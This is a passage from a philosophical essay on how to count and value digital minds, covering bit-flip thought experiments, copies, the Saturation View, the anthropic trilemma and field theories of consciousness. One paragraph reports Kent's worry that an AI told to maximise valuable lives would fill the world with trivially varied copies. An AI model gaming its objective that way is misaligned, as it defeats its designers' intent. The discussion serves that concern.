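This may be the best way for a type theorist to defend a sudden jump. When the lamp in the second machine gets brighter, the two experiences separate only slightly, and the number changes just because they are no longer exactly the same. This requires no abrupt break in any law of nature. But the defence works only if subjects are enough like sets, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that they are. They think it is wrongheaded to call each of two fields of experience a subject when the fields overlap almost completely and the system behaves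 almost exactly as a single subject would.

Nobody in the lamp example loses anything, whereas the person in Chalmers's example is enjoying a basketball game and suddenly experiences nothing. The woman in the second machine remembers the minutes before the flip, and the only change she could notice is a slightly brighter lamp. Chalmers's objection applies more directly to Olympia, whose whole toothache would come and go with the idle copies, and fairly well to the weakening callosum, where one rich experience would give way to two different ones.

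Familiar sudden changes, such as water freezing at 0°C or a beam snapping under a growing load, are better evidence for rapid change than for an exact threshold. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that, except in quantum cases, even changes like these have intermediate states if we look closely enough. Chalmers similarly argues that when a small cause has a very large effect, the effect still varies continuously with the cause and so takes every value in between. On his view, no combination of continuous laws can produce a truly abrupt break.

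Even in a digital computer, the voltage in a memory cell takes a short time to move between the levels for 0 and 1, and during that time the cell holds neither value clearly. If flipping that cell adds a mind, either the mind begins at one exact voltage or its beginning isn't perfectly sharp. A type theorist can reasonably say that the computation has no state during this interval, since designers make the machine wait until the voltage settles. But then it isn't clear how many minds there are during the interval.

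### Conserving experience

The sudden appearance of a new mind would also conflict with the conservation principle that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention, which ties the amount of experience to the amount of material. Flipping a bit adds no material, so by this principle it shouldn't add a whole mind's worth of experience.

The intuition that consciousness varies with the amount of brain is false in its strictest form. People lose consciousness under anaesthesia and regain it afterwards, while the amount of brain they have stays the same. The amount of neural tissue is also a poor guide to consciousness in people who are awake. Tononi and Koch point out that 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, or about 80%, are in the cerebellum, which apparently has little to do with consciousness. Patients who lose nearly all of it have slurred speech and an unsteady gait, but they don't complain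 that their experience has diminished.

A weaker version is that a given amount of suitable material can support only so much experience. This is more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the exploits. If the water computer's channels are wide enough for 1,024 slices, it can support at most 1,024 minds. An uncut machine with one mind then uses only a small part of its capacity. Slicing it, and labelling the slices if the type reading is correct, uses more.

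To exclude the exploits, the intuition has to imply something stronger, that the same material doing the same amount of work always supports the same total experience. Computationalists have little reason to believe this, because they think the material's organization determines whether there is any experience at all. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves advise against relying on any single intuitive reaction, since many people once found it intuitive that the sun went round the earth.

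### When there is no definite number

Schwitzgebel and Nelson avoid sudden jumps by denying that there is always a definite number of subjects. In an example they discuss from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, someone joins two conscious brains, one neural connection at a time, until there is a single subject. Either the number of subjects never changes, or there were never any subjects, or the number changes suddenly, or it changes with no sharp line between two subjects and one.

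Roelofs accepts that the number never changes, but only by holding that every collection of concrete things is a subject, including collections that nobody would normally consider conscious. Few people would go that far. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject a sudden change because each new connection makes only a tiny difference to how the brains work. They add that anyone who believes in sudden changes is committed to the very bold claim that no possible way of joining two subjects passes through even a moment of indeterminacy.

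Most scientific theories of consciousness arguably leave room for unclear cases. In global workspace theory, for example, it is hard to believe that there is an exact percentage of processes that information must reach to become conscious. The theory's supporters often call the entry of information into the workspace "ignition". Schwitzgebel's essay *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* suggests that an AI system could have half-ignitions, which make information available to some processes and not to others.

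Indeterminacy would let a type theorist deny that any trivial step creates a mind outright. Suppose there is definitely one mind while the two memories differ in fewer than 400,000 bits, there are definitely two once they differ in more than 1,600,000, and in between there is no fact about which number is right. Then no single flip takes us from definitely one mind to definitely two.

There still seems to be a first flip after which there is no longer definitely one mind, which is another sharp line. The usual answer is that the boundary of the unclear cases is itself unclear, as many people accept about heaps. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't much help a technician who wants to know whether her next flip will add another mind.

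The indeterminacy in the lamp example would also have a different source from the one in the joined brains. The two machines stay separate, and each woman has a definite experience. It is unclear only whether their experiences are similar enough to count as one, much as it can be unclear whether two performances are of the same song. If that is the only indeterminacy, the number of minds depends on how strictly we use the word "same". Bostrom rejects that kind of answer, even though he accepts fractional amounts of experience.

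Jonathan Simon's *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), which Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite as an opposing view, argues that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases. If a man is borderline bald, we can describe his hair, and anyone who understands the word "bald" will see why he is borderline. Simon thinks no description could do this for consciousness, because however we describe a creature's body and brain, we can conceive of a creature that fits the description and has no experience at all.

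If Simon is right, there is always a definite answer to whether a system has any experience, but not necessarily to how many subjects there are. In the lamp example, the type theorist and the token theorist agree that both machines support experience and disagree only about whether it is the same experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also say it is unclear whether arguments like Simon's apply to exact numbers between zero and one, which would be neither whole nor vague.

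They mention a more general reason why some philosophers can't accept indeterminate counts. Many people believe that nothing is vague at the most fundamental level. If it is a fundamental fact which experiences belong together in one subject, that fact can't be vague. This may explain why sharp lines seem less objectionable to Tononi and Koch, who regard consciousness as a fundamental property. Someone who thinks minds are complicated arrangements of simpler things has less reason to expect a sharp line.

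### Two runs on one machine

The number of minds can also be unclear when one machine alternates between several computations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, gives the example of current AI systems, in which clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Suppose each of these computations would produce consciousness if it ran alone. Shiller describes one view on which a cluster can contain many interwoven minds and another on which it can contain at most one. He considers both views coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

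Campero and colleagues list several questions that Shiller raises about such cases. The experiences might merge, a single subject might have a slice of one experience followed by a slice of another, or there might be just one incoherent blend. Shiller also asks what happens to an experience if someone pauses the computation halfway through for a thousand years. That question matters for interleaved runs because each one is paused while another runs.

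We can adapt the lamp example by letting one fast computer run both simulations. If it simulates the first woman for an hour and then the second for an hour, there seem to be two women, each paused half the time. An engineer can shorten the turns to a second, then to a thousandth of a second, and finally to a single step of the program. According to Tononi and Koch, one experience spans about a tenth of a second, so with very short turns the computer switches between the women many times during each experience.

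If there are two minds when the turns last an hour and at most one when they last a single step, the number must change somewhere in between, or become indeterminate. A computationalist has good reason to say there are two throughout, because each simulation goes through the same states in the same order however long the turns are, and neither uses information from the other. Defending the view that there is at most one mind seems to require giving some importance to the simulations' shared hardware.

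Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, develops a concept that could play this role. A system is "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm, do so consistently over time, and work only for that system. Human brains are fairly enbrained, but ordinary computers are less so because they reuse the same circuits for many purposes. Shiller suggests that enbrainment might affect how we identify minds. But it comes in degrees, so if the number of minds depended on it, we would again have to choose between a threshold, a fractional count and an indeterminate count.

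A shared machine can make the type and token theorists agree about the technician's flip. Suppose the computer runs identical simulations only once, and starts a separate run as soon as they differ. Before the flip there is only one run, so both theorists count one mind. When the technician brightens the lamp in one simulation, the computer starts a second run, and both count two. One flipped bit has created a mind on either view, but this seems less strange than the original example because the machine now does twice as much work. Perhaps the main difficulty with the original example was that both machines were already doing all the work a mind requires, rather than that the change was small.

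## What follows for ethics and for expectation

If flipping a bit can add a mind, then undoing the change removes one, which raises the question of whether the technician who resets the second machine has killed somebody. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention that if people can easily change the number of minds, they might have a duty not to reduce it, for the same reasons that make murder wrong, and a duty not to increase it when the new mind would suffer. They don't think computationalists have to accept either duty, because someone could adopt an ethical theory that doesn't count separate minds, or hold that unified consciousness is not enough for moral value.

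### Ending one mind and starting another

Their comparison with general anaesthesia and deep sleep is relevant to the first duty. Some people see nothing bad in such interruptions. Others may think the later benefits outweigh whatever is bad about them, since an operation can save a life and sleep lets someone function the next day.

The comparison is imperfect because the patient wakes up. After the technician copies the first machine's memory into the second, nobody will remember the minute with the brighter lamp. The copying is more like a sedative that leaves a patient awake but stops her from forming memories.

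How much the reset destroys depends on how long the machines have differed. If they have differed for a minute, the second woman loses a minute of memory, and everything else she remembers and cares about continues in both machines. If they have differed for thirty years, the reset erases thirty years of her friendships and plans, which seems close to killing. On the type reading, the number of minds falls from two to one in both cases, so the number is a poor guide to how bad the reset is. On the token reading, there are two minds before and after, though the second woman still loses the minute or the thirty years.

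Creating a mind raises a different problem. Suppose both machines simulate a woman in severe pain. On the type reading there is only one sufferer, and brightening the lamp in one simulation would create a second, so there is a strong reason to leave the lamp alone. Yet neither woman would have grounds to complain about the change, because each would have felt the same pain without it and only the lamp would have looked different.

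The two readings also differ on switching off a machine that matches another. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines learning that all of humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of the simulation are running in step. The organization that maintains them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one, or make a bet that gives it a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

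The expected number of surviving copies is one under both options, so someone who values each copy separately and adds up the results should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, because extra copies seem to add little as long as one survives. The type reading supports this preference, because keeping one copy for certain preserves everybody, while the other option has only a 1% chance of doing so.

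One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary caution about risk. Another replied that people are cautious with money because their last hundred dollars are worth less to them than their first hundred. Being cautious about copies for the same reason would require extra copies to be worth less already, which is what the caution was supposed to explain. A third commenter added the assumption that somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running, and thought indifference then looked more reasonable. The type reading also explains this, since everyone then survives whatever the organization does.

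Now suppose a lamp has a slightly different brightness in each of the 100 simulations. If any difference makes a separate mind, shutting down 99 of them kills everyone in 99 worlds. But the organization could first make the simulations identical and then switch off 99. The second step would end no minds. So either the first step was a mass killing, although people lost only the memory of how bright a lamp was, or the organization can get rid of 99 worlds of people without killing anybody.

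### Making three sufferers identical

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a similar temptation involving suffering. Alice, Bob and Carol are all suffering, and their computational states are very similar but not identical, so even on the type reading they are three subjects. If someone nudged their states until they matched, only one subject would be suffering on that reading. It might even seem better to make the person with the mildest suffering feel worse, if that were needed to match the others.

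To see how this works, suppose that Alice's suffering is 3 and that Bob's and Carol's is 5 each.

| Situation | Total on the type reading | Total on the token reading |
|---|---|---|
| All three slightly different, at 3, 5 and 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Bob and Carol made identical, Alice unchanged | 8 | 13 |
| Alice raised to 5 and all three made identical | 5 | 15 |

Raising Alice to 5 adds 2 units of suffering on the token reading but removes 8 on the type reading. On the type reading, even making all three identical at a level of 12 would reduce the total from 13 to 12, although each body would be in a far worse state than before.

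These results depend on adding up suffering across subjects. Someone who cares about average suffering would object on either reading, because the average rises from 4.33 to 5. One could also object that Alice feels worse while Bob and Carol feel no better. The type theorist has to answer that there is now less suffering in the world, even though nobody's has become milder.

The temptation mostly disappears if similar minds count as only slightly more than one. Under the similarity formula, three subjects with a similarity of 0.999 count as 1.0007 minds. Multiplying this by their average suffering gives a total of about 4.34 before the change. Raising Alice's suffering to 5 and making all three subjects identical increases the total to 5, so the change makes things worse. A type theorist therefore has a good ethical reason to care about degrees of similarity, whether or not fractions of a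 subject can exist.

### Repeated and nearly repeated lives

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks how valuable it is to run the same life more than once. In the paper's hypothetical case, a 21-year-old is dying, but her brain is intact, and engineers can scan it and continue her life as a simulation. They can run this one life *N* times, or scan *N* different people and run a life for each. They can run the lives at once on separate computers or one after another. The simulations are deterministic and have no effect on the outside world, so the only reason to run them is that the lives are good in themselves.

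Kent finds little reason to prefer simultaneous runs to successive ones if all of them are certain to finish. He distinguishes two views about repetition. According to "replication futility", running one life *N* times is no better than running it once. According to the weaker "replication inferiority", *N* repeats of one life are worth less than *N* different lives, but the repeats may still have some value.

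Futility follows naturally from the type reading, but Kent points out that a token theorist can also accept it, by holding that each run has its own experiences but that repeating them adds nothing of value. So the number of minds does not by itself determine the value of the runs.

It is harder to say why repeats should be worth less if they are separate experiences. The eleventh orange gives us less pleasure than the first because we get tired of oranges, but nobody gets tired of the simulated woman's life, since she doesn't remember the earlier runs and nobody outside is watching. Kent still has the intuition that creating a billion identical simulations is less good than creating a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be only slightly more grateful to hear that the same year would also run elsewhere. He suggests that fairness may also play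 a part, since giving one person *N* lives leaves nothing for the others.

Kent then makes the copies slightly different. Once or twice in each life, a point in the visual field briefly has a slightly different shade, with no later effects. Kent thinks that such a small glitch can't make much difference to what the lives are worth, so if a second identical life adds nothing, a second life with a glitch adds almost nothing. In other words, if *V*(*L*, *L*′) is the value of a world containing lives *L* and *L*′, and *d* is the distance between them, then *V*(*L*, *L*′) should approach *V*(*L*, *L*) as *d* approaches zero. A type theorist who counts every different experience in full has to deny this, because on her view the value jumps from one life's worth to two as soon as *d* is more than zero.

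This is a strong objection to combining that way of counting subjects with the assumption that each has full value, but it doesn't show which of the two to give up. A token theorist can reverse the argument. Two people in severe pain surely matter about twice as much as one, even if they differ only in how they see a lamp. If tiny differences can't affect value much, two identical people in severe pain must also matter about twice as much as one.

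Kent warns that an artificial intelligence told to create as many valuable lives as possible might fill the world with copies of whichever life was easiest to run. If its designers told it that exact copies don't count, it would probably make small, easy variations instead. They would have to tell it how similar two lives can be before they stop counting separately, and Kent has no general measure of this. He also warns against applying such a measure to living people, since saying that some group's lives are all alike is an easy way to dehumanize them. He suggests treating any two human lives today as infinitely far apart, but is less sure that two ants or two sheep are so different.

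### Farmed shrimp and the uniqueness of a life

The forum post that gave the example of adding two numbers in opposite orders is mainly about shrimp. Farms kill about 500 billion of them a year, and people kill about 25 trillion wild ones. The author guesses that there are 10,000 meaningfully different shrimp minds at birth and a million different environments, which makes only 10 billion different lives. On these figures, each kind of life occurs 50 times a year among farmed shrimp. If repeats don't matter, counting shrimp greatly exaggerates the amount of suffering.

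The argument about Alice, Bob and Carol, applied to shrimp farming, would change which reforms are worth making. Improving conditions on a tenth of farms would achieve almost nothing, because shrimp elsewhere would still live the same bad lives. A much smaller improvement on every farm would be better, since it could eliminate some kinds of bad life completely. Making farms more alike would also help, even if the average life became worse. In the ideal case, trillions of shrimp would live in identical conditions, and all their suffering would count as the suffering of one shrimp.

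The author admits the numbers are guesses, and they are probably far too low if small differences count. Forty-five independent details, each with two possibilities, give 2⁴⁵ different lives, or about 35 trillion. A commenter points out that a shrimp's vision may update 30 or more times a second, so two shrimp that have been conscious for a day are extremely unlikely to have had identical experiences. But the author treats uniqueness as a matter of degree, so lives that differ only in such details could still count for very little.

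If simultaneous repeats of an experience add nothing, successive ones presumably don't either. Trillions of shrimp have already suffered, so there would be no reason to prevent the same suffering from happening again. Likewise, torturing a person for millions of years wouldn't make things worse if she had already been through exactly the same torture. The author acknowledges that many people would find this hard to accept.

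The post rejects the token reading because of what it implies about the water computer. If slicing the computer creates a second mind, then it seems wrong to slice it and pour away one half of the water, but there seems to be nothing wrong with pouring away half the water without slicing. A commenter replies that experiences gain value as they happen. The second half adds no value at the moment of slicing and a little more with each moment it runs. If someone pours it away at once, it has no time to experience anything, so the result is no worse than pouring away half the water without slicing.

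The same reply applies to the lamp example. Suppose each woman's pain adds 5 units of suffering a minute. On the type reading, a flip that lasts one second adds only a twelfth of a unit, and a shorter flip adds less. Total suffering therefore changes gradually with the length of the flip, even though the number of minds jumps.

This reply answers the complaint that a momentary change has an enormous effect. It doesn't explain why the rate of suffering should double when a lamp gets slightly brighter, and if the technician leaves the lamp alone for a year, the flip adds a year of pain. The reply also fails for someone who thinks death is bad apart from the experiences it prevents. But as the commenter says, that person faces a sudden change in value whenever any mind starts and stops, copy or not.

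### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, offers a more precise way to value variety. It starts from a problem with judging how good a population is by adding up its welfare. If future people could copy digital minds, this method would imply that the best use of a fixed amount of resources is to run the most efficient happy life over and over. MacAskill thinks a world of many different excellent lives would be better.

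The draft arranges all types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. How good or bad an experience feels is not part of its type. Each experience lights up its own location and a small area around it, and further experiences in the same area add less and less. An experience of type *t* with positive welfare *u* contributes an intensity of

*u* · κ(*d*(*t*, *s*)/*R*)

at location *s*, where *d* is the distance between the two types. The function κ is 1 when the distance is zero and falls to 0 by the time the distance equals the reach, *R*. Adding up the contributions gives the total intensity *I*(*s*). A function φ then converts this intensity into brightness, rising ever more slowly towards a maximum of 1. The positive value of the world is

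∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*(*s*)) d*s*,

where *C*(*s*) is how much the location is worth when fully lit. By default, a similar calculation for negative experiences gives an amount to subtract.

A simple case shows what happens when two experiences differ slightly. Let the landscape be a line, with *C* equal to 1, and let each experience light a stretch of length 1 evenly with an intensity of 1. We can use φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), which the draft uses in its own toy example. One experience is then worth φ(1) = 1/2, and two identical ones are worth φ(2) = 2/3. If the second experience is a small distance δ from the first, their stretches overlap except for a piece of length δ at each end, so the total is

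(1 − δ) · 2/3 + 2δ · 1/2 = 2/3 + δ/3.

As δ shrinks to zero, the total approaches the value of two identical experiences, with no jump at zero. The table shows how much the second experience adds compared with the first.

| Second experience | Type reading, any difference counts | Token reading | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Slightly different (δ = 0.001) | 1 | 1 | 0.334 |
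| Completely different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The toy example exaggerates how quickly copies lose value. On the version MacAskill prefers, brightness rises almost in proportion to intensity until there are a great many similar experiences. In a follow-up post, also titled *The Saturation View*, he explains that until that point an exact copy would add almost as much as the original, and so would a copy with one background object in a different shade. He contrasts this with the type reading, which treats the two copies very differently.

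So a tiny difference matters only a tiny amount on this view, but only if the two machines already had an experience each, as the token reading says. The calculation can't determine the number of experiences and has to take it as an input. If identical machines share one experience, the lamp example starts with one experience and a value of 1/2. Brightening the lamp produces a second experience, and the value jumps to about 2/3. On MacAskill's preferred version, it nearly doubles.

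MacAskill doesn't tie the view to any theory of when experiences are identical. He tried basing it on the type reading, but found that the best possible future would then contain a huge number of lives that differ only in unimportant details, which is the sort of uniformity he wanted to avoid.

*Eigenism* (2026) also limits the value of repetition, using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the credit for a joint result. Lives that share information divide the credit for it equally. When *M* barely happy newcomers join a population of *N*, the fraction *M*/(*N* + *M*) approaches 1 as *M* grows, so their total contribution stays below a fixed limit. A life that differed from another in only one detail would presumably share the credit for almost everything else.

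### Objections to valuing variety

One objection is that the variety may benefit nobody. *The Reified Referent* describes two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In the first world, one has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In the second, both eat the meal. Both people would enjoy the massage and the meal equally, so neither has a reason to prefer either world, but the first world is better on the Saturation View. According to the post, this treats the world as if somebody were watching it from outside and getting bored.

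MacAskill accepts that the value lies in the pattern and not in a benefit to any individual. He compares it to variety within a life. Most of us would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if we could never get bored. This comparison is persuasive only if we treat separate people somewhat like parts of one life, which the objector refuses to do.

A commenter on *The Reified Referent* came to like the Saturation View through reasoning much like Kent's. If 100 identical experiences have the moral weight of one, changing the colour of one pixel in each should add at most a trivial amount. But if each of the 100 copies has full weight from the start, changing the pixels causes no jump in their total moral weight.

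Another objection is that the value of helping someone would depend on whether similar happy people exist elsewhere. If enough of them already live in other galaxies, making one more person happy achieves little, and we can't know whether they do. Forethought's draft reduces this problem by assuming that each experience lights only a minute part of the landscape, so most distant lives wouldn't overlap with ours. But in an infinite universe, every region might already be as bright as possible, so more happiness would make no difference. MacAskill leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another happy person would still make the world better by an infinitesimal amount. This preserves the ranking, but it seems to give a good life very little value.

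If negative experiences saturate in the same way as positive ones, another person's agony matters less when much similar agony already exists. With the toy function, the first unit of suffering at a location counts for 0.5, but the tenth adds only about 0.009. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and regards negative value as the strongest argument against his view.

The example of Alice, Bob and Carol shows both the view's strength and this weakness. Suppose each person's suffering falls at a single location. If the three are almost identical, their suffering adds up at nearly the same place, and its badness is about φ(13) = 0.929. Raising Alice's suffering from 3 to 5 and making all three identical gives φ(15) = 0.938, which is slightly worse, as it should be. But if they start in very different states, the badness is φ(3) + 2φ(5) = 2.42. Making them identical at 5 then reduces it to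 0.938, even though Alice suffers more and nobody suffers less.

MacAskill also considers adding up negative value in the ordinary way, which would avoid the result because the total would rise from 13 to 15. But happiness would then have an upper limit while suffering had none, so a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a nearly certain paradise. He also suggests treating all bad experiences as one type, so that a variety of tortures would be no worse than the same amount of one torture. That removes the incentive to make sufferers alike, but further suffering would still add little negative value if the single type saturated.

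### A lottery with copies

The number of minds may also affect what someone should expect to experience. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who runs as a computer program and buys a lottery ticket with odds of a billion to one. She suspends herself before the draw. If she wins, the computer wakes a trillion copies of her for ten seconds, long enough to see the result, and then merges them into one. If she loses, it wakes only one copy. If each copy counts equally, she should be almost certain that she will see that she has won.

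Smaller numbers make the calculation easier. Suppose that the chance of winning is *p* = 1/1000 and that a win produces a million copies. The counting rule is to give each subject who might exist a weight equal to the probability of the outcome that contains her, and then to find the winners' share of the total weight. If there are *n* subjects after a win and one after a loss, the expectation of having won is

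*pn* / (*pn* + 1 − *p*).

On the token reading, *n* is a million, so the expectation is 1000/1000.999, or about 0.999. On the type reading, a million identical copies are one subject, so the expectation is still 0.001. This looks like a clear advantage for the type reading, because on that reading she can't make herself expect to win just by running more machines.

The advantage disappears if the copies see different things. Twenty bits have 1,048,576 possible values, so a million copies can each see a different 20-bit number on their screens. If any difference in experience makes a separate subject, there are a million subjects on the type reading too.

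| Different experiences after a win | Expectation of having won, on the type reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

Yudkowsky describes the same trick, in which the copies each view a slightly different scene, forget the difference, and become identical again. He therefore doubts that ignoring identical copies solves the problem.

The labels don't affect the draw. A thousand such lotteries would typically produce one win, followed by a million subjects who see winning screens, and 999 losses with one subject each. Nearly all the subjects would be winners, but it seems wrong that someone could make winning her most likely future by arranging for the screens to show different numbers.

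### Ways to resist the result

She could accept it. Yudkowsky notes that she could then steer her future experience towards particular outcomes by using extra computing power for a few seconds, and nobody else could tell.

The merger makes this harder to accept. After the labels are gone and the copies have merged, there is one winner or one loser, and the counting rule again gives her a 0.001 chance of having won. When Yudkowsky described his lottery to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that she should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, and no loser turns into a winner. By the ordinary rules of probability, her expectation for fifteen seconds should therefore be

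0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999.

So either those rules don't apply to what she expects to experience, or we can't find the right expectation by counting the subjects at each moment.

We could instead divide her weight whenever she splits. The outcome in which she wins then has a weight of 0.001, however many copies share it and whatever their screens show. Merging the copies adds their weights back together. Yudkowsky observes that Born rule probabilities appear to behave this way, but he sees no obvious reason why copies on ordinary computers should follow the same rule.

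Dividing the weight also makes it matter whether copies are made one at a time or all at once. In the discussion of *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*, someone considers a person who is copied 99 times in succession. If her chance of being the original halves each time, it ends at 0.5⁹⁹, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Another participant thinks it is a mistake to multiply the halves. If all hundred resulting people count equally, the chance is 1 in 100. Dividing her weight equally would also give 1 in 100 if all 99 copies were made at once, even though the same hundred people would exist at the end.

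A more radical response is to deny that she can expect to become any particular later person. On this view, later people will have various experiences, and some will remember being her, but no further fact makes any of them her future. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe. He doubts that a truly selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear by reasoning that somebody else would hit the ground.

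We might also ask what she should do instead of what she should expect. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* measures expectation by how many chocolate bars someone would give up for her copies. On the approach it describes, she values the average benefit to the copies that will exist. In the lottery with a million copies, an offer to give every copy two bars after a win would be worth only 2/1000 of a bar in advance, so she shouldn't give up one bar for it. If she valued the total number of bars instead, the same offer would be worth 2,000 bars. Labelling the screens doesn't change either value.

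A comment on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* argues that nothing constrains probabilities of this kind except a theory of how to decide. Wei Dai, replying to Yudkowsky, similarly favours a decision theory in which people choose between whole courses of action and never need to predict which copy they will be. But he admits that many of our preferences depend on what we expect to experience, and that there is no obvious way to translate them into such a theory. Twelve years later, he said he knew of no significant progress.

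Dai imagines someone who will be tortured in an hour and can make copies of herself who won't be. Suppose she makes 999 copies and puts them in identical rooms. A type theorist who counts subjects would give her a one-half chance of being tortured, since the identical copies count as one subject in comfort and she is one subject in pain. If each room had a different number on its door, the copies would count as 999 subjects and the chance would be one in a thousand. The torture would be just as long and painful either way, so it is hard to believe she has a good reason to number the doors.

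## Theories of consciousness that reject the set-up

Tiny reversible changes to a computation can change the number of minds only if running the right computation is enough for a mind. If minds need something more, the machines in these thought experiments may never have been conscious. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy favour this response, but they find its simplest version uninteresting, because anyone can insist that minds need human brains and that water pipes aren't brains. They ask what consciousness would have to be if no slicing mechanism, however elaborate, could turn one conscious system into two that each have the original experience.

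### Three requirements and a field

They suggest that a theory should provide three things:

1. A physical measure of how conscious a system is.
2. A physical explanation of why experience is unified and why it has an edge.
3. A reason why evolution would have made use of consciousness, as the theory describes it.

A theory could omit the third, because consciousness might be a by-product that affects nothing, but they would be more confident in a theory that included it.

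Field theories of consciousness identify a mind with a region of a physical field that has a certain energy and shape, regardless of what the neurons are computing. A physical field is a quantity with a value at every point in space, such as the electromagnetic field that the electrical activity of neurons produces throughout the brain. The field's energy provides a measure. Because the field is continuous, its unity needs no further explanation, but its edges do. Some fields might also speed up certain analog calculations, in which case natural selection could favor brains that use them.

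Slicing a region of a field leaves each part with less energy than the whole. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that this may create two points of view, but think the total amount of consciousness would not increase. Each half might be slower, make more errors, contain less detail or feel less intense. The cut might even destroy the pattern, because a complicated field may not repeat itself in any direction, whereas a water gate works the same way throughout its depth.

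Whether the total stays the same depends on how experience varies with energy, which nobody has measured. Suppose a region with energy *E* has an amount of experience *E*ᵏ. After an even cut, the two halves together have

2(*E*/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ*E*ᵏ.

If *k* is 1, slicing doesn't change the total amount of experience. If *k* is 1/2, slicing still increases the total, but only by about 41%. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves allow that the relation between experience and its physical basis may be far from linear.

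It is also unclear why each half should feel less. An ideal cut halves the total energy but leaves the field at each point as strong as before. If the intensity of a pain depends on the field's strength and not its volume, each half feels as much pain as the whole did. Energy also can't be the only thing that matters, because the magnet in an MRI scanner puts far more field energy into a patient's head than her brain produces, and patients don't report a correspondingly greater experience. So the theory relies heavily on the field's shape.

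### Where a mind ends

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, develop the second requirement. The much-discussed binding problem is to explain how the sight of a chair, the smell of a garden and a twinge of back pain can belong to one experience. The boundary problem, which Gregg Rosenberg first described in detail in 1998, is to explain why the binding stops where it does. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divide it into five questions. Why does experience seem to have a sharp edge? Why is your point of view not that of a cell or a small part of your brain? Why is it not that of a choir or a city? Why can't you share other people's experiences? And how does the boundary shift from moment to moment while you seem to remain the same person?

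Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find that existing field theories answer these questions only in part. Mostyn Jones explains the privacy of minds by the fact that electromagnetic fields weaken quickly with distance, though they never quite end. This doesn't explain which of the many strong fields inside one skull is you. Ward and Guevara choose a field from the thalamus, deep in the brain, because it represents the surroundings, the self and possible actions. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that a computer playing Go with a camera and a robotic hand would meet a minimal version of this condition.

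Their own proposal uses topology, the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Field lines can form closed loops that enclose a region, which they call a pocket. They identify each pocket with a subject. A pocket also has a beginning and an end in time, so it is a four-dimensional object.

Another attraction of topology is that it may not depend on the observer. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If exact synchrony bound experiences together, these observers would also disagree about which minds exist. Changing the observer's motion stretches a field without altering its topology, although Gómez-Emilsson (2023) says in *The View From My Topological Pocket* that he isn't certain this holds for every topological feature of the electromagnetic field.

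A single system could contain billions of pockets, most of them tiny and very brief. Rosenberg worried that theories of this kind are "panpsychism run wild". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that we readily accept many other enormous numbers, such as the 30 trillion cells in a human body. They think you seem to be one lasting person because only one pocket at a time includes the activity of your immediate memory, and each such pocket inherits information from the last.

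How often rich pockets appear is a bigger problem than how many pockets there are. Gómez-Emilsson guesses that a moment of human experience lasts a few dozen milliseconds. If each moment lasts 30 milliseconds, a person who is awake for 16 hours has about 1.9 million of them, and each is a separate subject with a full human view of the world. Someone who believes this can hardly object to the idea that pressing a button creates a rich mind, because they already accept that a person looking at a chair creates about 33 every second.

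### Cutting a vortex

In *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, Gómez-Emilsson applies the theory to slicing. He argues that pushing a barrier through a vortex either destroys the vortex or changes the topology, which takes energy and produces something other than two copies of the original.

This is right for some cuts, such as a board lowered along the axis of a whirlpool, which blocks the circulation. But a thin horizontal plate across a tall whirlpool could leave two shorter whirlpools, one above the plate and one below, turning in the same direction. So topology alone doesn't rule out slicing. The field theorist has to show that the pockets in brains have no direction, like the whirlpool's axis, across which a cut would leave two pockets.

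A pocket can also appear or vanish after a very small change. Gómez-Emilsson describes one that lies around a vortex and an anti-vortex and disappears when the two meet and cancel. A simple field in the plane behaves in this way. At the point (*x*, *y*), let the field's arrow be

(*y*, *c* − *x*²).

If *c* is positive, there is a vortex at (√*c*, 0) and an anti-vortex at (−√*c*, 0). Some field lines form closed loops around the vortex, and the outermost loop passes through the anti-vortex. If *c* is zero or negative, there are no closed loops. Raising *c* even slightly above zero therefore creates a pocket, and lowering it back to zero removes the pocket.

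On this theory, the number of subjects jumps from zero to one. But the area of the pocket is proportional to *c*^(5/4), so when *c* is 0.0001, the area is 1/100,000 of what it is when *c* is 1, and the field inside is much weaker. The new subject has almost no energy, and presumably almost no experience. This is an advantage over the type reading, on which brightening a lamp adds a woman who sees a whole room.

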